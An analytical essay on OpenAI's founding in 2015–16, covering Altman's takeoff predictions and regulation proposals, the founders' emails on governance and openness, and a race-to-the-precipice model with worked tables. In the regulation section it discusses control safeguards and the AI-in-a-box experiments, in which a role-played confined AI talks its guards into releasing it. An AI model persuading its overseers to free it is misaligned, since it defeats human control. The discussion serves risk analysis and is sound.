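Altman was much more cautious than Musk about dates. He found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether machine intelligence was ten years away or a hundred, and in part 2 he wrote that SMI was "probably still decades away". He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to be sure that it was very far off or would never happen. But he conceded that while computers had gone from Pong to virtual reality in forty years, he saw little progress in what seemed really hard, such as learning and creativity.

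Altman worried that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", so that things got out of control very quickly. He added in parentheses that it might instead be more gradual, "and we may barely perceive it happening". He gave no odds for either. The gradual version isn't very comforting, because a soft takeoff gives people time to respond only if they notice it.

### Is progress a double exponential?

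Altman gives a mathematical argument for the vertical curve. "Progression of machine intelligence is a double exponential function," he writes. He reasons that human-written programs and computing power are improving exponentially, and that self-improving software will also improve exponentially.

But two exponentials multiplied together are just one faster exponential. Suppose software becomes twice as good every year and computers become twice as fast every two years. After t years their combined effect is

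2^t × 2^(t/2) = 2^(1.5t)

This is one and a half doublings a year, or one every eight months, and the doubling time stays constant. Multiplying by a third exponential would shorten the doubling time, but it would still be constant.

In a double exponential, one exponential sits in the exponent of the other, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. If capability doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third, it has doubled 2^t − 1 times after t years:

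capability = 2^(2^t − 1)

Capability grows even faster in Bostrom's case of falling difficulty, because each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. With diminishing returns, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table compares these patterns, starting from a capability of 1.

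| Years | Doubles every year | Software and hardware multiplied | Double exponential | Each doubling takes half as long | Each doubling takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | infinite | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 23 | 128 | | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 32,768 | | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 181 | 2.1 billion | | 6 |

The two trends that Altman could point to in 2015 fit the third column, where the result after five years is 181. His term fits the fourth, where the result is about 2 billion. His image of a curve that suddenly goes vertical best fits the fifth, where capability is 24 times its starting level a month before the two years are up and about 730 times a day before. An ordinary exponential has no point where it suddenly goes vertical. It only appears to have one on a chart, and the apparent bend moves when the scale changes.

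Altman may have used "double exponential" to mean that the growth rate would itself grow exponentially, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil had since at least 2001. Hardware trends in 2015 did not support this. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, and that July Intel said its own pace had slowed to about every two and a half years. Self-improving software might progress this way if each gain made the next one come sooner. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued in 2008 over whether that would happen, and Altman assumed it would when he called progress a double exponential.

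Urban's essay includes the opposing view, that each step in intelligence may be exponentially harder than the one before. Under that assumption, growth in the last column of the table becomes linear instead of explosive. Much smaller effects matter too. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, capability still becomes infinite after ten years. If each takes 10 percent more time, capability after ten years is only about 150 times what it was, compared with 1,024 times for steady yearly doubling. Yet the first three doublings take 2.7 years in the first case and 3.3 in the second, so anyone measuring progress during those years would struggle to tell the two apart. Altman's hedge about gradual progress therefore has better support than his formula.

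### One algorithm away

Altman also describes how AI could advance suddenly without improving itself. He suggests that human intelligence may come from a small number of algorithms running on a lot of computing power. His undergraduate adviser had become excited about AI again because brain research made it seem possible that there was only one algorithm to find. Altman writes, "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away."

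If computers are already fast enough and only the program is missing, progress could be invisible until the day someone writes that program. Bill Gates made the same argument on stage with Musk at Boao. According to 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015), Gates said that once people had put the brain's learning algorithm into silicon, they would reach superhuman level almost at once.

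In a footnote to part 2, Altman assumes that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and that neurons fire five times a second on average, which comes to 5 × 10^14 signals a second. The fastest computer of early 2015, China's Tianhe-2, managed about 3.4 × 10^16 operations a second, which also exceeded Legg's estimate of 10^16. On the most direct reading of Altman's numbers, with one operation per signal, Tianhe-2 was nearly 70 times faster than necessary, and the hardware for a sudden jump already existed. But one operation per signal may be far too few. If a synapse needs a thousand, Tianhe-2 was about fifteen times too slow.

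Even then, the algorithm would have to learn. Twenty years of brain activity at Altman's rate is about 3 × 10^23 operations, which would have taken Tianhe-2 fifteen weeks. That is slower than Gates suggested, but it would still count as a hard takeoff if the result was vastly superhuman.

Altman's argument has a weakness, because it rests mostly on ignorance. He says nobody understood in any meaningful way how human intelligence works. That is a good reason to be unsure how far away AGI is, but it doesn't make it likely that only one algorithm is missing. He also points out that human brains don't look very different from chimpanzee brains yet produce wildly different abilities, a comparison Yudkowsky had also used. But much of what people can do comes from language and from knowledge built up over thousands of generations, so the comparison may overstate how much a small change to a brain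 can do by itself.

### Rules for the first machine

Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015) calls on the US government and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). In an ideal world, he writes, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happens with the first SMI seems likely to be very important. His five proposals depend on that premise to different degrees.

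| Proposal | What it requires | Does it assume the first SMI matters most? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Regulators look worldwide for groups that are training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies periodically show what their systems can do, but not how | Partly |
| Safeguards | Past some checkpoint, developers work only on air-gapped computers (ones with no network connection), a human approves each step of self-improvement, and outsiders review parts of the code | No |
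| Limits on the first SMI | It can't harm humanity directly or indirectly. It detects other SMIs but takes no action against them. Otherwise it has no effect on the world | Yes |
| Funding | Groups that follow the rules get plenty of money, especially for safety research | Partly |
| Long-term plan | Governments work out how people can live safely with SMI, perhaps by merging with it | No |

Monitoring would be useful even if many companies reached SMI at about the same time, but a worldwide search for hidden projects makes the most sense if one project could gain a decisive lead. Similarly, safety research is worth funding no matter who reaches SMI first, but paying the "good guys" to go faster only helps if being first matters.

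The limits on the first SMI depend completely on the premise, and they are the strangest part of the plan. A system that has no effect on the world can't cure diseases or earn money, so no company would have a commercial reason to build it. It also can't give its owner power over everyone else, though Altman doesn't present the limits as protection against an owner. The ban on acting against rivals is part of that protection, because a machine that could shut down every competing SMI would give whoever controlled it a permanent unilateral advantage.

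The drawback of the ban is that someone else could build a second SMI without any such limits, and the first could only report it. People would then have to stop the second SMI themselves, which they could probably do only in a slow takeoff. Altman also compares the rule against harming humanity to Isaac Asimov's "zeroth law" of robotics. Asimov's law also forbids a robot from allowing humanity to come to harm through inaction, so if a rival SMI threatened humanity, that law would require the first SMI to act, while Altman's second limit would forbid it. Altman's limits are consistent only if the first SMI is allowed not to intervene. He admits that nobody knew how to build any of them in.

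Requiring human approval of each self-improvement step addresses speed directly and would help no matter who came first, but how much it would help depends on the size of the steps. If a review takes a week and each step makes the system 1 percent better, capability grows by about 68 percent in a year. If each step doubles capability, the system can still double 52 times in a year, and the reviewers have a week to understand each doubling. A regulator would have to limit the size of the steps as well as how often they happen. Altman himself wasn't optimistic about this proposal. He thought such safeguards might catch accidents, but that humans would always be the weak link. He cited the "AI-in-a-box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked some of his human guards into letting him out.

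Altman wanted the rules to cover deliberate misuse as well as accidents. He expected the first serious dangers to come from humans and SMI working together, for example to attack financial markets or air traffic control. These are crimes a malevolent group might commit. He didn't discuss the possibility that a respectable company would win the race and keep the power, even though he thought SMI would most likely be built by a very smart, well-funded group with US companies involved in some way.

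Altman planned to enforce the rules largely through funding, since venture investors and big companies don't want to break major laws and would be reluctant to fund anyone who did. This works on people who obey the law anyway, but slowing down the "bad guys" would depend on finding them. Altman thought a lone inventor in a garage was possible but unlikely, and a large project is easier to find. He also wanted a new agency, because he believed the US government had lost the technology industry's trust. His precedent for government control over private research was SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers that the government had classified. He dismissed the worry that regulation would let another country take the lead, because US companies had a large head start in talent.

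In 2015 Altman wanted governments to search the world for SMI projects so that they could regulate them. By 2023 he ran one of the leading projects, and he used the difficulty of such a search as a reason to go ahead. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published that year, he, Brockman and Sutskever argue that stopping superintelligence would require something like "a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

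Many AI researchers thought this was premature. A *Popular Science* writer, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, claimed that genuine researchers were not worried about superintelligence "sneaking up on them". Another article used Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu, to make the case against killer robots. Dario Amodei, a physicist by training who later co-founded Anthropic, was then a researcher working under Ng.

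At the end of part 2, Altman thanks seven people for reading drafts of both posts, listing "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)" first. He also thanks Karnofsky, who had doubted a hard takeoff in 2011, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. The seven can't all have agreed about takeoff speed, so the thanks are not evidence that any of them endorsed the posts. The word "especially" suggests that Amodei contributed more than the rest, but without the drafts, outsiders can't tell whether he made Altman's warnings stronger or more cautious.

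## The plan for OpenAI, May to December 2015

On May 25, 2015, less than three months after calling on governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence, Altman emailed Musk about building advanced AI themselves. He thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing it. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought many of the top 50 or so people would join. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, the staff would earn start-up-style rewards if it worked, and the project would "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

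Altman goes straight from the claim that nobody can stop AI to the idea that he and Musk might build it first. In March he had wanted governments to monitor AI projects and slow some of them down, which doesn't require stopping AI. He also doesn't explain what Google would do wrong if it won. His conclusion follows only if the first AGI matters much more than the second and a new competitor wouldn't make the outcome worse. He doesn't mention takeoff speed in the email, but the first condition depends on it, because in a slow takeoff the winner might gain no more than an ordinary commercial lead.

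### First, and then for everyone

On June 24 Altman sent Musk a plan in five parts. The mission was to "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building. They would get a competitive salary and shares in Y Combinator, so their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would also have an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source and what to keep back. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

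This plan spreads the use of AGI widely but leaves the decisions about it to four billionaires and Altman. That might not matter much in a soft takeoff, since other labs would soon have AGI too. But in a hard takeoff, those five people would hold the advantage that Altman didn't want Google to have, and everyone else would have to trust them to give it away. Musk seems to have accepted this. According to Vanity Fair's *Elon Musk’s Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (2017), he thought it better to get superhuman AI first and then distribute it than to let technology or government elites conceal it.

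In June, Altman also mentioned a letter calling for regulation. He suggested releasing it once the lab was under way, with a message about what constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off the letter.

### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gives a more personal reason for founding OpenAI. In April 2026 he told the jury that Page, Google's co-founder, had predicted in a conversation with him that AI would bring utopia. Musk thought Page wasn't taking the risks seriously. By Musk's account, Page then called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favors humans over future digital life-forms. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes Musk's testimony that this insult is "the reason OpenAI exists".

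The dates make this account hard to accept. Musk testified that the conversation took place in 2015, and *The New York Times* has placed it at a party for his 44th birthday that July. But Altman had proposed the lab in May, and Musk had agreed to the plan in June. Isaacson's biography puts the argument in 2013, before Google bought DeepMind. If Isaacson is right, the insult could have helped turn Musk against Google, but he didn't start a lab for another two years. Musk also had a reason in 2026 to tell the jury a story in which he founded OpenAI on principle. The quarrel is better evidence of Musk's distrust of Page than of his reason for founding OpenAI. It helps explain why he feared Google in particular, since an owner who didn't mind machines replacing people would be dangerous even if he kept full control of the machines.

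### A second key

The founders did much of their planning in person. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalls many dinners about AI that year, especially in the summer, many of them with Musk.

By October they were discussing money and governance. In an email described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman suggested that Musk start by committing $100 million. He also proposed a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. He and Musk would be its first two members, and they might add three more over the following year. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

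Under this proposal, Altman, who was organizing the lab, and Musk, who was paying for it, would also have been the only members of the Safety Board, at least at first. The board could have stopped a researcher from publishing something dangerous, but if Altman and Musk agreed on a bad decision, there would have been no one else on the board to stop them.

On November 20 Altman proposed making the idea a legal rule. The directors would be himself, Musk and Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, and they would elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. In the reply that OpenAI published, Musk didn't mention the rule. He wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator and thought an ordinary company with a parallel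 nonprofit would probably be better.

In another email that month, Musk instead favored an independent charity focused on "strong AI distributed widely to humanity". He proposed calling it "Freemind" because anyone would be able to use its AI, unlike what he saw as DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts anyone who uses it. Tolkien's heroes destroy the ring rather than use it, whereas Musk and Altman planned to build strong AI first and share it widely. Altman preferred the name "Axon" or something related to Alan Turing. Musk liked the idea of a Turing-related name but wanted to avoid any hint of the Turing test, which sounded "too much like we are replacing humans".

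In the same exchange, Musk accepted that he would have to admit he was involved, even if that did some harm to SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief".

### What OpenAI told the public

Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, sent Musk a draft of the launch post on November 22. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk said $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, so they should announce $1 billion. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't.

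On December 8 Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs. Musk reminded Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. One sentence changed in a revealing way:

| Version | How widely to share AI |
|---|---|
| Musk's draft, December 8 | "as broadly as possible", so that its power is "not overly concentrated" |
| Altman's draft, December 8 | "as broadly as possible", and not "in the hands of the few" |
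| Launch post, as reprinted on December 11 | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
| Launch post, as it now stands on OpenAI's site | "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" |

Both drafts contain a warning about concentrated power and set no safety limit on sharing. By the launch three days later, the founders had dropped the warning and added a limit with the word "safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reprinted the text with that word on launch day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the next day. OpenAI later removed "safely" without changing the date on the post, so anyone who reads only the current version would conclude that OpenAI launched with a less cautious promise than it did.

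The rest of the post is fairly guarded. OpenAI (2015) wrote that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly", which covers loss of control over the machine and misuse by its owner. It said the arrival of human-level AI was hard to predict, and it didn't discuss how fast AI might improve afterwards. OpenAI said it would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Encouragement leaves room for exceptions, but the post didn't mention a Safety Board, a rule on board consent or the need for regulation.

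Altman went further in an interview with Levy, published the same day and quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but said it would be open source and that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone." That answer is very hard to reconcile with the emails of October and November, in which he had planned to hold back dangerous technology. The promise required no sacrifice from OpenAI in 2015, when it had nothing dangerous to release, and it helped with recruiting.

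Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower a "Dr. Evil" who used its technology. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman said that most humans are good, so together they can contain the bad ones. He thought "many, many AIs" would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. A single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else would be much more dangerous, he thought, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

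### What the founders put in the legal documents

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, but two different texts have been dated to that day. A copy of the original is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI sent to California's attorney general. In it, OpenAI says it will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In the text that The Verge dates to the same day, OpenAI says it will seek to "distribute" its technology for the public benefit "when applicable", and that its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

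The second text must be a later restatement. On its form, California asks for the articles of incorporation and all amendments, and the copy stamped in August 2017 has only the "open source" wording. Confusing the two texts makes the 2015 promise look weaker than it was, because open-sourcing a program means publishing its code for anyone to use and change, while a company can distribute a program by selling access to it. Even so, "seek to" and "when applicable" left OpenAI wide discretion, and the certificate didn't specify who would decide when open-sourcing applied.

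The bylaws, which took effect on January 4, 2016, did not include the "second key". They did not create a Safety Board or require the board's consent to dangerous releases. The directors could still have blocked a release, because the bylaws gave them control of all the corporation's activities, but the bylaws did not require anyone to ask them first. The board could also have created a safety committee by majority vote.

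The board also differed from the one Altman had described. The 2017 form lists three directors: Altman, Musk and Chris Clark, OpenAI's president. It doesn't list Sutskever or the two outsiders. Under the bylaws, two of the three directors made a quorum and could decide any vote, so Altman and Musk could approve a release by themselves.

### Can many AIs restrain a bad one?

Altman's answer to Levy works only if no AI gets far ahead of the rest. Suppose 1,000 equally capable AIs exist, and one starts improving while the others stand still. Suppose also that the others can combine their capability perfectly, which is a generous assumption, since 1,000 chess beginners working together would not match a grandmaster. After ten doublings, the leader is 1,024 times as capable as before and stronger than all the others combined. With a million AIs, it needs 20 doublings. Making AI a thousand times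 more widespread therefore gives the others only ten more doublings. That is a decade if each doubling takes a year, and someone would probably notice and act in that time, but it is only ten weeks if each takes a week.

A hard takeoff undermines the public plan, as the blogger Scott Alexander objected within a week of the launch. The plan would work best in a soft takeoff, where rivals can keep up even without it and one company is least likely to gain control of the world.

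The comparison with people has problems even if takeoff is slow. Good people outnumber bad ones, but that helps only when defending is about as easy as attacking. Defending against the engineered virus Altman had written about in February would be much harder than attacking with it. Billions of well-meaning people can't stop such a virus if they learn about it after it has spread, and it isn't obvious that billions of well-meaning AIs could.

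People also differ from one another more than copies of a program do. If each of 1,000 AIs has an independent 1 percent chance of turning against its users, about ten will turn and the other 990 can respond. But if all 1,000 run the same open-source code and the danger comes from a flaw in that code, there is a 1 percent chance that they all turn at once, so having many AIs does not reduce the risk of losing control.

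The private plan conflicts with the public one, so it doesn't fix it. An AI strong enough to restrain a dangerous rival is probably dangerous itself, so a Safety Board that did its job would withhold it, and only OpenAI would have it. Past some level of capability, the founders couldn't both give everyone powerful AI and keep dangerous AI under their own control.

### One more team in the race

A new lab could also make AI less safe by putting pressure on the others. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They assumed that the first AI would be so powerful that only the winner of the race would matter.

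In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards rivals. At e = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

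Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is the one where teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, because the team gets s instead of s(1 − e).
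- In the 1/n of races it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε.

The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, unless the teams were so safe to begin with that they had room to spare.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can afford that much safety and no more. There is also a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability and weaker teams take more risks. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

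| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Throughout the table, the danger rises with the number of teams. It is always lowest when teams have no information about capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry. When enmity is low, however, full information can be safer than partial information, as the lower half of the table shows. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk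 falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five.

OpenAI's openness would change several of these quantities at once. Publishing results reveals a lab's capability to its rivals, which raises the risk compared with ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing discoveries to lower enmity, since it can build trust. But sharing also brings teams' capabilities closer together, which acts like a lower μ and leaves skimping on safety as the main way to win. In the first and third cases, the risk for a given number of teams depends only on the ratio μ/e, so openness helps there only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the differences in capability.

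Brockman's neutral group had a rival from its first day, and enmity was high. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI to try to kill it. He wrote that DeepMind seemed to be "planning to go to war over this" and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Fear of a dictator also raises enmity, and so can make people more likely to lose control of AI. If a lab's founders think a rival's success would mean permanent rule by one person, their enmity, e, is close to 1, and the model implies that they will accept a large risk of disaster to prevent it.

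The founders could have objected that OpenAI would be more careful than its rivals. The paper doesn't cover a team that is careful on principle, but its assumptions allow one to be added. With two ordinary teams, e = 1, μ = 1 and neither team knowing any team's capability, including its own, the risk is 50 percent. If a third team joined and always chose complete safety, it would win one race in 24 if the other two didn't react. But they respond to the extra competition by cutting their safety from 0.50 to about 0.48, which leaves the overall risk at 49.9 percent. A third ordinary team would have raised it to 67 percent. By this calculation, being careful avoids most of the harm of joining a race but brings almost no benefit, unless the careful team is also much more capable than the others.

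The model simplifies by assuming that teams choose once and can't negotiate, that there are no regulators, and that a second AI can't correct the mistakes of the first. The last of these amounts to assuming a hard takeoff. In a soft takeoff, both this objection and the one about runaway leaders are much weaker.

### A race that was coming anyway

Altman had already given the founders' reply in his first email, where he argued that AI is "going to happen anyway", so staying out won't prevent a race. The model partly supports this. With e = 1, μ = 1 and no information, a third team raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent, but a sixth only from 80 to 83. If many companies were about to join, one more would do little harm, and it might do some good if it was unusually careful.

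In 2015 it wasn't clear how many serious competitors there would be. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI research groups, and Altman told Musk in October that Mark Zuckerberg probably wouldn't donate because he had a lab of his own. But few of these groups shared DeepMind's stated goal of building AGI. If the race that mattered was the one to AGI, OpenAI was closer to being the second or third team than the sixth. Even if AGI was "going to happen anyway", a new lab could make it happen sooner, and bringing it forward by two years would leave two fewer years for safety research.

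The Manhattan Project, Altman's own comparison, illustrates how such reasoning can go wrong. It began because physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one, but the project went ahead. In his email, Altman did not estimate Google's lead or describe what would persuade him that a rival lab was unnecessary.

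The harm OpenAI could do by joining the race also depended on how well it did. In the model, when every team knows how far along the others are, the leader can be as careful as its margin over the second team allows. On launch day Musk told OpenAI's staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". A competitor that far behind gives the leader no reason to be less careful. OpenAI's founders hired people to catch up, and DeepMind would come under pressure to take less care only as they succeeded.

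## The January 2016 emails on whether AI research should be open

Hassabis sent Musk his objections to OpenAI on January 2, 2016, three weeks after its launch. *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reprints the exchange from the court exhibit. Hassabis brought up the interviews in which OpenAI's founders had been "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI", and presumed Musk realized that this would not "somehow magically solve the safety problem". He wrote that there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*, published on December 17, 2015, for the more obvious arguments, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

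The emails' timestamps are in several time zones, converted here to Pacific time. Hassabis wrote at 8:12 in the morning, and Musk forwarded his email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman six minutes later. Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied at 9:06, and Musk answered him at 9:11 with only "Yup". The exhibit contains no reply to Hassabis.

Sutskever wrote that Alexander's article was "concerned with a hard takeoff scenario". He argued that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easier for an unscrupulous person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe AI, which would then take off. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, but that it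 was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

The copies released in 2024 redacted Hassabis's name, but the exhibit at the 2026 trial shows it, so we now know the warning came from OpenAI's main competitor. The Verge misquotes him as denying that openness would solve "the AI problem", which sounds like a doubt about whether openness helps anyone build AI. His word was "safety". He had a commercial reason to dislike openness, because DeepMind was ahead and OpenAI was promising to give its work away. But he wasn't defending secrecy in general, since DeepMind published much of its research and later that month described AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, in *Nature*.

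### Alexander's argument

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander begins with a parable set in the 1920s. Wealthy and educated people fear that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world, especially if it corners the supply of uranium. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T Ford parts, and they send instructions to every household. But a builder who makes a mistake blows up the whole hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres are gone.

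Alexander then replaces Levy's Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test for as long as it takes to be confident. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if they start level. Dr. Good can test carefully and still win only with a head start, perhaps because the best researchers have joined Dr. Good's team. If Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can use the same work, and the head start disappears. Alexander concludes that openness lets "the most careless person in the world" decide how fast AI research goes.

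Whether that outweighs the benefits of sharing depends on how fast takeoff is, how hard AI is to control, and who is building it. Alexander says little about cases where takeoff is soft but control is hard, or where every builder is careful, so those parts of the table are extrapolations from his reasoning.

| Takeoff | Control | If every builder is careful | If some are careless or malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
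| Soft | Easy | Openness helps, because many groups have similar AI and nobody has a monopoly | It still helps, because the others can usually contain them |
| Soft | Hard | It helps, because more people can work on control | Mixed: more groups make mistakes, but early mistakes are small enough to study and fix |
| Hard | Easy | It makes little difference, because whoever is first pulls away anyway | It harms, because the one who pulls away may be malicious |
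| Hard | Hard | It harms if it brings rivals so close that nobody dares to stop and test | It harms most, because one careless builder is enough |

Alexander gives several reasons to expect a hard takeoff, in which, for example, an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 is building a ring around the sun by February 1. He writes that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence, because human brains changed very little between spears and nuclear weapons. People accumulated knowledge, which is different from becoming more intelligent.

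His point about size is stronger. He suggests that human brains are largely scaled-up versions of simpler ones and that the width of the birth canal limits their size. Computers have no such limit, so researchers who understood cow-level intelligence might reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by multiplying that number by ten. AI labs have since made their systems far more capable, partly by training larger networks. But simulating ten times as many neurons takes at least ten times as much computing power, and someone has to pay for and build the machines.

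He also compares AI to vehicles. No one built a vehicle that could go as fast as a person until 19th-century Britain, but it took only four more years to build one twice as fast. Vehicles then ran into limits. If their speed had kept doubling every four years, starting from 20 kilometers an hour, they would have passed half the speed of light within a century. The comparison is a good reason to think AI won't pause at human level, but a hard takeoff also requires it to keep accelerating long afterwards.

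The two versions of the essay differ on how likely fast progress and difficult control are. In the text now on his blog, Alexander only asks what would happen if progress were fast or control difficult. In the copy of the Slate Star Codex essay that the Future of Life Institute posted under the date December 17, 2015, he says he thinks AI will become superhuman "very quickly, very dangerously", and in a way that is hard to control without preparation. Sutskever followed a link to the blog, but it isn't clear which text was there on January 2. His summary is closer to the milder version because it puts both points as ifs.

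### Is monopoly worse than an accident?

Alexander also argues that OpenAI's founders were worrying about the wrong danger. He considers the ways an AI monopoly might be terrible and finds each less frightening than extinction. Microsoft once dominated computing with Windows, but Apple and Google later outcompeted it. Rich people might get better AI, but software costs almost nothing to copy. If a company became strong enough to threaten the government, the government would break it up. The company could escape this only in a hard takeoff, where its AI improved too fast for officials to notice. In that case, giving everyone AI wouldn't work either. If AI stayed obedient during a hard takeoff, Dr. Evil would be a real threat, which would be a reason not to give him the research.

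Alexander's dilemma is a good one, but it leaves out the speeds in between. Suppose capability doubles every three months. Legislatures often need years to pass a law, so a government might well react too late. A leader six months ahead of a rival would be four times as capable, but if the leader published everything and the rival needed only a month to absorb it, the leader would be only about 1.3 times as capable. So publishing could keep rivals level at some speeds where a government couldn't.

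Alexander also assumes the government would be neutral, but it could be the monopolist itself, or depend too much on the company to act against it. He asks whether Larry Page would really be a worse ruler than the politicians on offer if a company secretly took over the world. He would still prefer constitutional government, but he considers losing it much less bad than human extinction. A founder who feared permanent dictatorship could reply that it would also close off humanity's future and that its probability matters as much as its severity, but Alexander doesn't estimate the probability of either dictatorship or extinction.

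At the end, he considers the more charitable explanation that OpenAI was a desperate attempt by Dr. Good to get ahead, with help from academics and open-source programmers. If so, he hopes OpenAI has "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Altman had already proposed two such processes in private, the Safety Board and the rule about board consent, but the bylaws included neither.

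### What follows from Sutskever's reply

Sutskever describes a hard takeoff as the article's scenario and never says that he expects one. He attaches two conditions, but leaves them out of his conclusion that OpenAI should become less open as it gets closer to building AI.

The step is reasonable if the possible loss is large enough. Let q be the chance that takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. Let L be the damage that openness does in that case, and B the good it does otherwise. Being closed is better when

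qL > (1 − q)B

If the damage is a thousand times the benefit, q only has to be above about 0.1 percent. Sutskever could have thought a hard takeoff very unlikely and still written this email, so it is evidence that he took the idea seriously but not that he expected it to happen.

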